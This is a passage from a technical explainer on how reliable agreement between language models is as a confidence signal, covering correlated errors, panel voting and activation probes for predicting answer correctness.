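| Error correlation ρ | Share of questions with full agreement | Accuracy when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 95.2% |
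| 0.25 | 64% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the models' errors triples the error rate of unanimous answers, from 1.5% to 4.8%. Agreement is more reliable when there are more possible answers, because models that are wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong answer. With four options and independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the error rate of unanimous answers would be 0.2%. Interpreting agreement requires knowing how often the models fail on the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

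### Choosing the same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used answers recorded by two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't rise simply because both models are accurate.

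When two models both answered a question wrongly on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Every pair on Hugging Face and nearly every pair on Helm matched more often than random choices would.

Some of these matches have an obvious cause. A Llama model that reads images and its related text-only model agreed on 97% of their shared errors. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which had no public connection that the researchers knew of, agreed on 99.87% of theirs, so anyone using one to check the other would have learned almost nothing.

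The researchers then fitted a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression predicts an agreement rate of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02.

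Kim and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the effect of accuracy but do not test them. Models may be converging as they improve, and other researchers have found similar internal representations in different networks. Some wrong options may also be closer to the truth than others, so that better models prefer them. Another possible cause is that models stop making careless errors as they improve, so a larger share of the questions they still miss may have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. When the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer are scored as sharing an error.

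Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. In the Helm data, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company. For the same reason, a user who asks a stronger model to confirm a weaker one's answers will tend to trust those answers too much.

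### A vote of fifteen models

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

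The 87% may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which counts pairs of models. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, guessing alone would produce a much higher figure than it would for pairs. Two models that guess among three wrong options would average 67% by that method, because even when they choose different options, one of them counts as having chosen the most popular one.

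Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but their results only partly support this. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and its accuracy was almost ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%. It lost to the top four because each of the eleven weaker models had a vote that counted as much as Gemini's. Someone choosing a model at random for questions on Colombian law would do better with the vote, though they would do better still with the best model if they knew which it was.

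The paper also reports that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and concludes that the group as a whole knew the answers. But fifteen models choosing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% is weak evidence of what the models know.

The ten hardest questions suggest some reasons why models fail on the same questions. Two were about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. One had a faulty option that gave a percentage as thirty in words and ten in figures. The court ruling is the most worrying case for ordinary users, because models trained before a change in the law can all confidently give the old rule.

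### An apparently contradictory result

Tan and colleagues found far less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The researchers concluded that such errors are mostly specific to one model.

The two results can both be correct because the experiments differed. Tan and colleagues' models wrote free-text answers, so there were many more ways to be wrong than on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. Tan and colleagues also compared only one pair of models, which came from different companies and differed greatly in size, while Kim and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs, including pairs of closely related models.

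The largest difference may be in what each percentage counts. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% covers all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, and it counts an overlap only if Llama repeats the error in every sample. Suppose that Llama got 40% of these questions wrong, was fully consistent on 40% of those, and gave Qwen's answer on 60% of those consistent errors. The overlap would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%. These invented numbers show that the overall overlap can be low even if the models often agree when both are wrong.

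A figure like 9.6% is more useful for someone checking Qwen's answers, but they also need to know how often Llama agrees with Qwen's right answers. Suppose Qwen answers 100 questions with complete consistency and gets 20 wrong. Llama repeats 9.6% of these errors, or about two, and agrees with 70 of the 80 right answers. The models then agree on about 72 answers, of which about 2.7% are wrong, compared with 20% of all Qwen's answers.

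Now suppose the questions have four options, and the second model also fails on 70% of the 20 questions Qwen got wrong, choosing the same option as Qwen in 60% of those cases. If it agrees with the same 70 right answers, about 8 of the 78 agreed answers are wrong, or about 11%, so the check still helps, but much less than before.

### Shared errors between GPT and Claude

The audit in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mostly concerns a model's agreement with itself. In it, 53 students sampled 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The audit compared how consistent a model's answers were with whether the majority answer was right, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is zero when two rankings are unrelated.

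The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but it was only 0.20–0.38 on GPQA and 0.31–0.59 on AIME, where confident errors were often spread over different numbers. These values understate the relationship somewhat, because a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot reach 1.

GPT-4.1, whose high-agreement GPQA answers were wrong 48% of the time, had the lowest correlation on both tests. It dates from April 2025, though the audit calls it a frontier model, and its majority answer was right on only 48% of the GPQA questions. On a subset of 48 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 58% and 36%.

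The 48% error rate therefore should not be applied to models that do much better on GPQA. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of 0.8 on 77% of the questions. If another model reached that agreement equally often but answered only 10% of the test incorrectly, at most 13% (10/77) of its high-agreement answers could be wrong.

The order of the answer options explains part of the agreement. When the audit shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini lost much of its accuracy and GPT-4.1 lost less, dropping from 0.46 to 0.39. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of which answer was there. Two models with the same position bias would sometimes agree for a reason unrelated to the question.

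The audit compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. For each pair, it estimated how often their wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model chose each answer letter.

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Match expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

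The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. The rates are close to Kim and colleagues' 60%, although the sample sizes are tiny. Both companies' models also gave these shared wrong answers with high average self-consistency, so comparing each model's repeated answers to the same question would not have exposed most of them. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. According to the audit, some of those questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

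### A formula for unanimous errors

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) proposes a statistical model of how often a panel of language models will agree on a wrong answer. It assumes that every member of the panel has the same chance p of answering a given question correctly. This chance varies between questions, and its average is the members' mean accuracy a. The more p varies, the higher the correlation ρ between the members' errors, because they all tend to fail on the hard questions. When a member is wrong, there is a probability s that it gives a wrong answer common to the whole panel. Otherwise, it gives a wrong answer of its own.

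Liu calls the share of questions on which all M models give the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. It equals

floor = s^M × Π_{j=0}^{M−1} ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1

The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all give the shared wrong answer. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of the questions. With ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.767 × 0.825, or 12.3%. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the floor is also 12.3%. If a wrong model gives the shared wrong answer only half the time, the floor drops to a sixteenth of that, about 0.8%.

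Correlated failures are much less harmful when the models' wrong answers differ. Liu measured how correlated the failures were and how often the wrong answers differed for a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. MMLU-Pro in the table is a general knowledge test with ten options per question.

| Test | All four agree on a wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
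|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The panel was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems, so agreement was an excellent confidence signal on that benchmark. Liu describes the floor as near zero on mathematics and higher on science. OlympiadBench is an exception, because it consists of hard mathematics problems but has a floor of 4.0%, above GPQA's.

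The floor can look misleadingly low, as in the GPQA row, because it counts wrong unanimous answers as a share of all questions. A user needs to know what share of the unanimous answers are wrong. The panel agreed on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong, so the floor is 3% but the error rate among unanimous answers is about 23%.

Liu inspected these six answers. Two were correct but differed in format from the answer key. In a third, the models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. Counting only the first two as correct raises the accuracy of unanimous answers to 22 out of 26, or 85%.

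All six cases involve free-text answers, although the paper reports grading GPQA by option letter. This may explain why the panel's consensus was right on only 37% of the questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet 4.6 alone in the audit. It also means the low GPQA floor may not apply to the usual four-option test.

The formula predicted the panel's accuracy to within 2.8 percentage points on average over seven tests, and the floor to within 0.9 points. Liu calls it parameter-free because nothing was adjusted to match those results. Its inputs are the models' accuracy, the correlation of their errors and the distribution of their wrong answers, which must still be measured on a few hundred questions with known answers. The version that assumes a single shared wrong answer fails on MMLU-Pro, where it predicts a floor of 41% instead of 14.3%. Liu's final predictions use the measured frequencies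 of up to six common wrong answers.

### When a large majority must be right

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, derive a condition that needs no assumption about difficulty. Let π be the share of answers that match the most common one, and let c be the share that are correct. If the most common answer is wrong, π is the share of a single wrong answer. Now suppose the wrong answers are spread out enough that no single one accounts for more than 1/L of them. In that case

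π ≤ (1 − c) / L ≤ 1 / L

So if π is greater than 1/L, the most common answer must be right. For example, when L = 2, a wrong answer can make up at most half of all answers, so an answer with a 60% share must be correct. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

L differs between questions, and finding it requires knowing the correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated it by showing charts to three vision-language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A program drew each chart in eight styles from the same data, so the correct answer was known and was the same for every style. When a model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50. A threshold based on the median would be 67–75% agreement, but half of those questions had a lower L and needed a higher threshold.

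The tests measured each model's agreement with itself, but the algebra works equally well for the pooled answers of several models. It describes the underlying distribution of answers, not a small sample. In a sample of eight, the winning answer's share tends to be higher than its share in the underlying distribution, because chance helps decide which answer wins.

Rewarding agreement can make the problem worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They attribute this to the training concentrating the model's answers whether they are right or wrong, which lowers L. However, Liu reports that training small models on the consensus of other models recovered most of the gain from training on correct answers. A panel of different models can correct some of the mistakes that a single model repeats in its own consensus.

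### Better answers and better confidence

Liu's strongest evidence for agreement comes from comparing ways to choose an answer. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. The panel's four models then each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions, and the system chose the solution whose answer had the most support. Liu compared this method with self-consistency and four trained reward models, which score written solutions. A process reward model scores every step, and an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. The table gives accuracy in percent.

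| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process) | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process) | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (outcome) | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B (writes a critique) | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Panel agreement | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
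| A perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The panel was first or tied for first on every test without training on labelled solutions. On MATH-500, where the reward models should be strongest, it was significantly better than every reward model except AceMath. On GPQA, it was significantly better than every reward model except the larger process reward model, but its lead over self-consistency was not significant. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem.

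Agreement may not explain all of the panel's advantage, because the panel also added three other strong models. Its vote solved 70% of the AIME 2024 problems, while Qwen's 12 solutions included a correct one for only 56.7%, so the other members could evidently solve problems that Qwen could not. A fairer comparison would have had the reward models score the panel's solutions too. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 to 77%, although that is a difference of two problems.

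Liu separated the effect of diversity from that of model strength by comparing answers from a panel of different models with repeated samples from each model, averaged over the panel. With two to four answers, using different models improved accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but changed it by only −0.8 to 3.6 points on GPQA and AIME 2025. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different companies, so most of the correlation remained even across companies.

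The same experiment on AIME 2024 also measured how well the level of agreement separated right decisions from wrong ones. Agreement between different models did this worse than agreement between repeated samples from one model, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. Liu calls this a difference in calibration, though AUROC measures ranking. The suggested reason is that a model's own samples repeat its errors consistently, which limits accuracy but makes it clearer which decisions are right. The experiment used only 30 problems, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

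Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models improved AUROC on every task, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they scored the answers of one fixed model, while Liu scored each group's majority answer. A panel can be good at detecting one model's errors but worse at detecting errors in its own majority answer.

Agreement also worked well on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all the models' programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they disagreed. A program can be wrong in many ways, so two faulty programs rarely behave identically.

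### Agreement about objects in images

A task with tempting wrong answers is a harder test. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, asked vision-language models to draw a box around the object that a sentence describes. They used 1,142 images from a test designed to mislead, where the images also show several objects of the same kind that do not fit the description. For example, a sentence might ask for the car that is not silver. The researchers counted models as agreeing when their boxes overlapped enough.

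With Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which are about equally accurate, the chosen region was correct 31% of the time when only one model supported it, 60% when two did and 85% when all three did. Measuring agreement didn't require labelled examples or access to the models' probabilities.

Combining models from different families also improved accuracy more than combining models from one family. On the test's main accuracy measure, which also rewards precise boxes, combining models from three families scored 54.6, compared with an average of 49.2 for the individual models. Combining three Qwen models raised the score from 50.0 to 52.5. In a pool of eight models, errors were more strongly correlated within families (0.63) than between them (0.47).

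The 85% accuracy of unanimous answers is still well below what independent errors would produce. Each of the three models is right about 63% of the time, and the images have four competing objects on average. If the models' errors were independent and spread evenly among those objects, unanimous answers would be right almost 99% of the time. Boxes drawn too loosely around the right object may explain some of the gap, but shared confusion probably explains much of it.

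Sato and colleagues also compared Qwen's self-consistency with agreement between models. They counted Qwen as confident if at least seven of its eight samples agreed.

| | Two or more models agree | Other models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen is confident | 85.0% correct (579 cases) | 33.3% correct (39 cases) |
| Qwen is not confident | 55.8% correct (360 cases) | 29.3% correct (92 cases) |

The top right cell shows the benefit of a second opinion. When Qwen was confident but the others contradicted it, it was wrong two times out of three, and self-consistency did not reveal this. But there were only 39 such cases, with 26 errors, compared with about 87 errors in the 579 cases where Qwen was confident and another model agreed. Disagreement therefore exposed roughly a quarter of Qwen's confident errors, far fewer than Tan and colleagues' low overlap might suggest, because all the models can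 mistake an object for the same look-alike.

The researchers examined the remaining failures of another group of three models, one of them very strong. In 72% of the failures, none of the models had found the object, so no way of combining their answers could have helped. In the other 28%, at least one model had found it, but the system chose another box, sometimes because two models had agreed on the wrong object.

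### Why more agreement cannot settle the matter

It might seem that with enough models and enough questions, one could work out from the answers alone whether a consensus is reliable. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They consider AI agents that decide which items, such as submitted papers, to pass to a human expert. Their theorem assumes that the agents share a representation Z of each item, and that their decisions depend on whether the item is acceptable only through Z. Let η(Z) be the probability that an item with representation Z is acceptable. For any number of agents and any way of combining their decisions,

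error rate ≥ average of min(η(Z), 1 − η(Z))

Suppose the agents can sort papers into only two groups of equal size, A and B, and that 90% of the papers in A and 30% of those in B are acceptable. The best policy is to pass A and reject B, which is wrong for 10% of A and 30% of B, or 20% of all papers. Adding a hundred more agents that sort papers into the same two groups cannot reduce this error rate.

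By the theorem, the agents' outputs also do not depend on η. If only 10% of the papers in group A and 70% of those in group B were acceptable, the agents would produce the same outputs and agree just as much, but the same policy would be wrong 80% of the time.

Some statistical methods estimate raters' accuracy from their pattern of agreement. These methods assume that the raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which cannot be confirmed from the outputs. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is often false for language models.

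Agreement can still be useful evidence, because the theorem concerns only what outputs alone can prove. Liu's panel was nearly always right when it was unanimous on MATH-500, so it is reasonable to expect it to do well on similar problems. But that expectation comes from a test with known answers, and the same panel's unanimous answers were wrong 30% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The theorem also makes the strict assumption that all the agents share a representation. An agent that notices something the others miss does not share their representation, and adding it can lower the minimum error.

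Chang and Zhang recommend checking a random sample of the items that the agents did not pass. In their example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those. To estimate how many of the other 800 are acceptable, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 5% of all submissions, the experts would need to read 192 of them. They would need to read just as many if there were thirty AI reviewers instead of three.

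## How is certainty read from activations?

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer is correct. It can be trained on questions with known answers, which also show how far a user can trust agreement between models. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway, but it requires access to the model's files.

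### Building a probe

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer each of them.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Choose a layer and a token, such as the last token of the answer, and record the hidden state there for every answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the hidden states.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

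Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability p that the answer is right:

z = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In many models with about 7 billion parameters, d is 4,096. As a smaller example with d = 3, suppose the hidden state is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and b is 0.1. Then z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the probability p is 0.69. If z were 0, p would be 0.5.

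Fitting means finding the weights that minimize the average loss over the training answers. With y as the label, the loss for one answer is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The answer in the example has a loss of 0.37 if it is right and 1.17 if it is wrong. If the probe had given it a 0.99 probability of being right, the loss for a wrong answer would have been 4.6. Because confident mistakes increase the loss so much, fitting the probe pushes its probabilities towards the actual share of right answers, at least for questions like those in the training set.

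With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred answers, a regression can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights and test the probe only on new questions. If the model answered each question several times, all the answers to one question should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can score well by using features specific to questions it was trained on.

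A good score on new questions shows that the hidden states contain information related to correctness, but not that the model uses it when it answers. To test that, researchers have to change the activations.

### The first predictors

Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor of this kind, which they called P(IK), for "I know". It estimates how likely a model is to answer a question correctly when sampling at temperature 1. If 21 of 30 samples are right, the target is 0.7. Unlike P(True), which assesses a proposed answer, P(IK) is computed at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

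The researchers added a small output layer to the model and trained the model to predict P(IK), whereas most later work on probes keeps the model's own weights fixed. The predictions were good on the kinds of question the model had trained on but were poorly calibrated on new tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a math problem, even though the model had trained only on questions without this help.

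A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Because the difference was small, much of what P(IK) measures may be how hard a question is for any model.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, left the model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its activations. They wrote or collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and gave them to the model as input. They trained the classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. The table gives its average accuracy on two 32-layer models. Guessing would score about 50%.

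| Layer | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| Last | 64.5% | 71.1% |

When asked directly, with a few labelled statements in the prompt, OPT-6.7b was only 54% accurate. The probability of a sentence was also a poor guide to its truth. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mainly because the false sentence is shorter. The classifier gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 90%.

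The classifier was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, which is the more useful case. There were 245 of these, about half of them true. Using layer 28, the best layer for them, the classifier ranked the sentences fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% because it rated too many as probably true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

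GPT-4 judged 84% of these sentences correctly from their text alone. A much stronger model was therefore a better check on OPT-6.7b than OPT-6.7b's own activations were.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that later researchers mostly replaced the small neural network with a linear classifier. A linear classifier can only take a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state. Its success is therefore better evidence that the hidden state already contains the information in a simple form, because a neural network might compute some of that information itself.

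### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

A correctness probe needs labelled answers, and semantic entropy needs several samples for every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, combined the two methods so that a user needs neither:

1. The model writes one answer to each training question, always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers record a hidden state.
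2. The model writes ten more answers at temperature 1, from which the researchers compute the semantic entropy.
3. They label each entropy "high" or "low", placing the cut-off where the values within each group are closest to the group's mean.
4. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

For example, if the entropies were 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3 nats, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.6. Nobody has to know the right answers. Once trained, the probe needs one generated answer instead of ten. A version that uses the last token of the question needs no generated answer, so a system could abstain before writing anything.

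The researchers tested the probes on open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For short answers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. The AUROC was only slightly lower when the probe used the question alone. Some of the highest scores are misleading. The BioASQ question set contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe can do well on it by recognizing the type of question.

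A second experiment is stronger evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B each TriviaQA question along with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of the chance of high entropy had mostly been around 0.9, and it also fell, even though the probe was trained only on questions without passages.

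Kossen and colleagues then used the probes to predict whether answers were correct. On familiar question sets, their average AUROC was within 0.03 of that of probes trained on correctness labels, and on unfamiliar sets it was higher. The probes take less computation than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, but they predicted correctness less well.

Probes trained to predict semantic entropy also share its limitations. Even a probe that predicted it perfectly would miss self-consistent errors, because the training data labels them as low entropy, and it would mark questions with several right answers as uncertain. A probe trained on correctness can do better on self-consistent errors, as Tan and colleagues found, because its labels mark them as wrong.

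Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier for probes to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts about the world. In their tests, probes predicted semantic entropy with a clearly higher AUROC than other probes predicted correctness. However, semantic entropy has the advantage only in how accurately probes predict it, not in how well it indicates errors.

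### Choosing the layer, token and pooling

The best layer to read depends on both the model and the task. Azaria and Mitchell got the best results from layer 20 in one model and layer 16 in the other, but from layer 28 for sentences the first model had written. Early layers deal more with the wording of the input, and the last ones with choosing the next token. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers worked best for short answers, but middle layers were often better for full sentences, where the next token may have little to do with the uncertainty of the whole answer.

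When a model reasons at length before it answers, researchers must also decide how to use hidden states from thousands of tokens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the options in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which made the model. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback.

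The researchers trained probes on all 36 layers, at seven points from the start of the reasoning to its end, and with three kinds of pooling. Pooling turns the hidden states of many tokens into one set of numbers of fixed size. With x_t as the hidden state of token t and N as the number of tokens, the three kinds are:

- Mean pooling takes the plain average, (1/N) Σ_t x_t.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ_t a_t x_t, where the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q. The vector q is learned, so the probe can give more weight to some tokens than to others.
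- Covariance pooling computes two learned sets of 64 weighted sums for each token, multiplies every sum in one set by every sum in the other, and averages the 4,096 products over the tokens.

Covariance pooling captures which activations are high at the same time. Suppose two activations each alternate between 2 and 0 over four tokens. Each has a mean of 1, but their average product is 2 if they are high on the same tokens and 0 if they are high on different ones, so only covariance pooling distinguishes the two cases directly.

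Probes on layers 19 to 24 were best at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Attention pooling and covariance pooling did this equally well, but attention pooling gave probabilities that were persistently too high, while covariance pooling was much better calibrated. The researchers therefore chose a covariance probe at layer 21, using activations from late in the reasoning. They seem to have picked it by its scores on the test questions, which probably makes those scores somewhat too favourable.

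Probes had an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had begun to reason. This is possible because a model can already have an answer before it reasons. When the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B had to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same stated confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

An early probe may also detect whether the news articles in the prompt contain the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model answered about 90% of questions correctly when the articles contained the answer and about 30% when they didn't. If a tenth of the prompts contained the answer, a signal that detected only this would have an AUROC of about 0.62, which would explain only part of the probe's success.

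The probabilities of a model's immediate answers also give information about correctness before it reasons, without a probe. The researchers calculated the entropy of these probabilities for the 32-billion-parameter model's most likely immediate answers. In the lowest-entropy third of questions, 54% of the immediate answers were right, compared with 35% in the middle third and 9% in the highest. Reasoning raised these figures by only two to four percentage points. Using a classifier based on these probabilities to choose when the model could skip its reasoning saved 30–47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

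### Better calibration or better ranking?

The researchers also trained probes for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and this time used separate validation questions to choose the layer and the pooling. The table compares the probes with each model's stated confidence.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
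| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, the probe was better calibrated than the model's own stated confidence but ranked answers no better. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. Rescaling could correct this overconfidence using labelled answers, which the probe also needed for training. A fair test of calibration would therefore compare the probe with rescaled stated confidence, but the study does not report one for forecasting.

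The GLM results are more favourable because the probes also ranked answers better. However, GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during the reasoning, so the probe could use the draft. On the 423 test answers with no draft and a usable stated confidence, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055 and not statistically significant. In a similar check on GLM-4.5-Air, the advantage was 0.110 and statistically significant.

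A test on competition mathematics included rescaled signals. The researchers trained probes on easier problems, using the hidden state of the last token before the final answer. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probability, and a much lower ECE. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still ranked answers better than token probability, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, but rescaled stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

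The probe for the forecasting model also responded to changes in the evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from prompts or inserted misleading ones, then compared the change in the model's stated probability with the change in the probe's estimate. Both changed in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast noticeably but left the written reasoning the same. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of these.

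This makes the probe useful for finding influences that the reasoning does not mention. But if a probe follows the model's confidence when false evidence changes it, the probe cannot show a user that the evidence is false. The model adopted the misleading article's claim, and openly cited it, on 81% of the questions where the researchers inserted such an article.

### Human uncertainty in activations

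Researchers have also tried to predict things other than correctness from activations. Moore and colleagues examined whether language models are uncertain about the same questions as people. They tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were original models and half were their instruction-tuned versions.

Human uncertainty was measured in two ways. The first is the entropy of people's answers, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. If 70% of people choose one of four options and 10% choose each of the others, the value is 0.68. The second is the average time people take to answer, which measures how uncertain individuals are.

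The models' output probabilities were weakly to moderately correlated with human uncertainty on 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, which older adults had answered in an earlier study. The correlation was inconsistent on reading comprehension and very weak on opinion questions. It almost disappeared when the models had to write their own answers to the general-knowledge questions.

Instruction tuning made nearly every measure less similar to human uncertainty on the multiple-choice version of the general-knowledge questions. Although it worsened calibration in the results described earlier, it improved the calibration of some measures when the models wrote their own answers.

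The researchers then fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict human uncertainty from the hidden state of the last token. This is like a correctness probe, but it predicts a number instead of a right-or-wrong label. In every model, predictions from the best layer correlated substantially better with human uncertainty than any measure based on the output probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, which the paper calls an extreme example, the correlation was about 0.6 from the activations and 0.32 from the probabilities. The entropy of people's answers became easier to predict in later layers, while the correlation with response time stayed fairly flat across layers.

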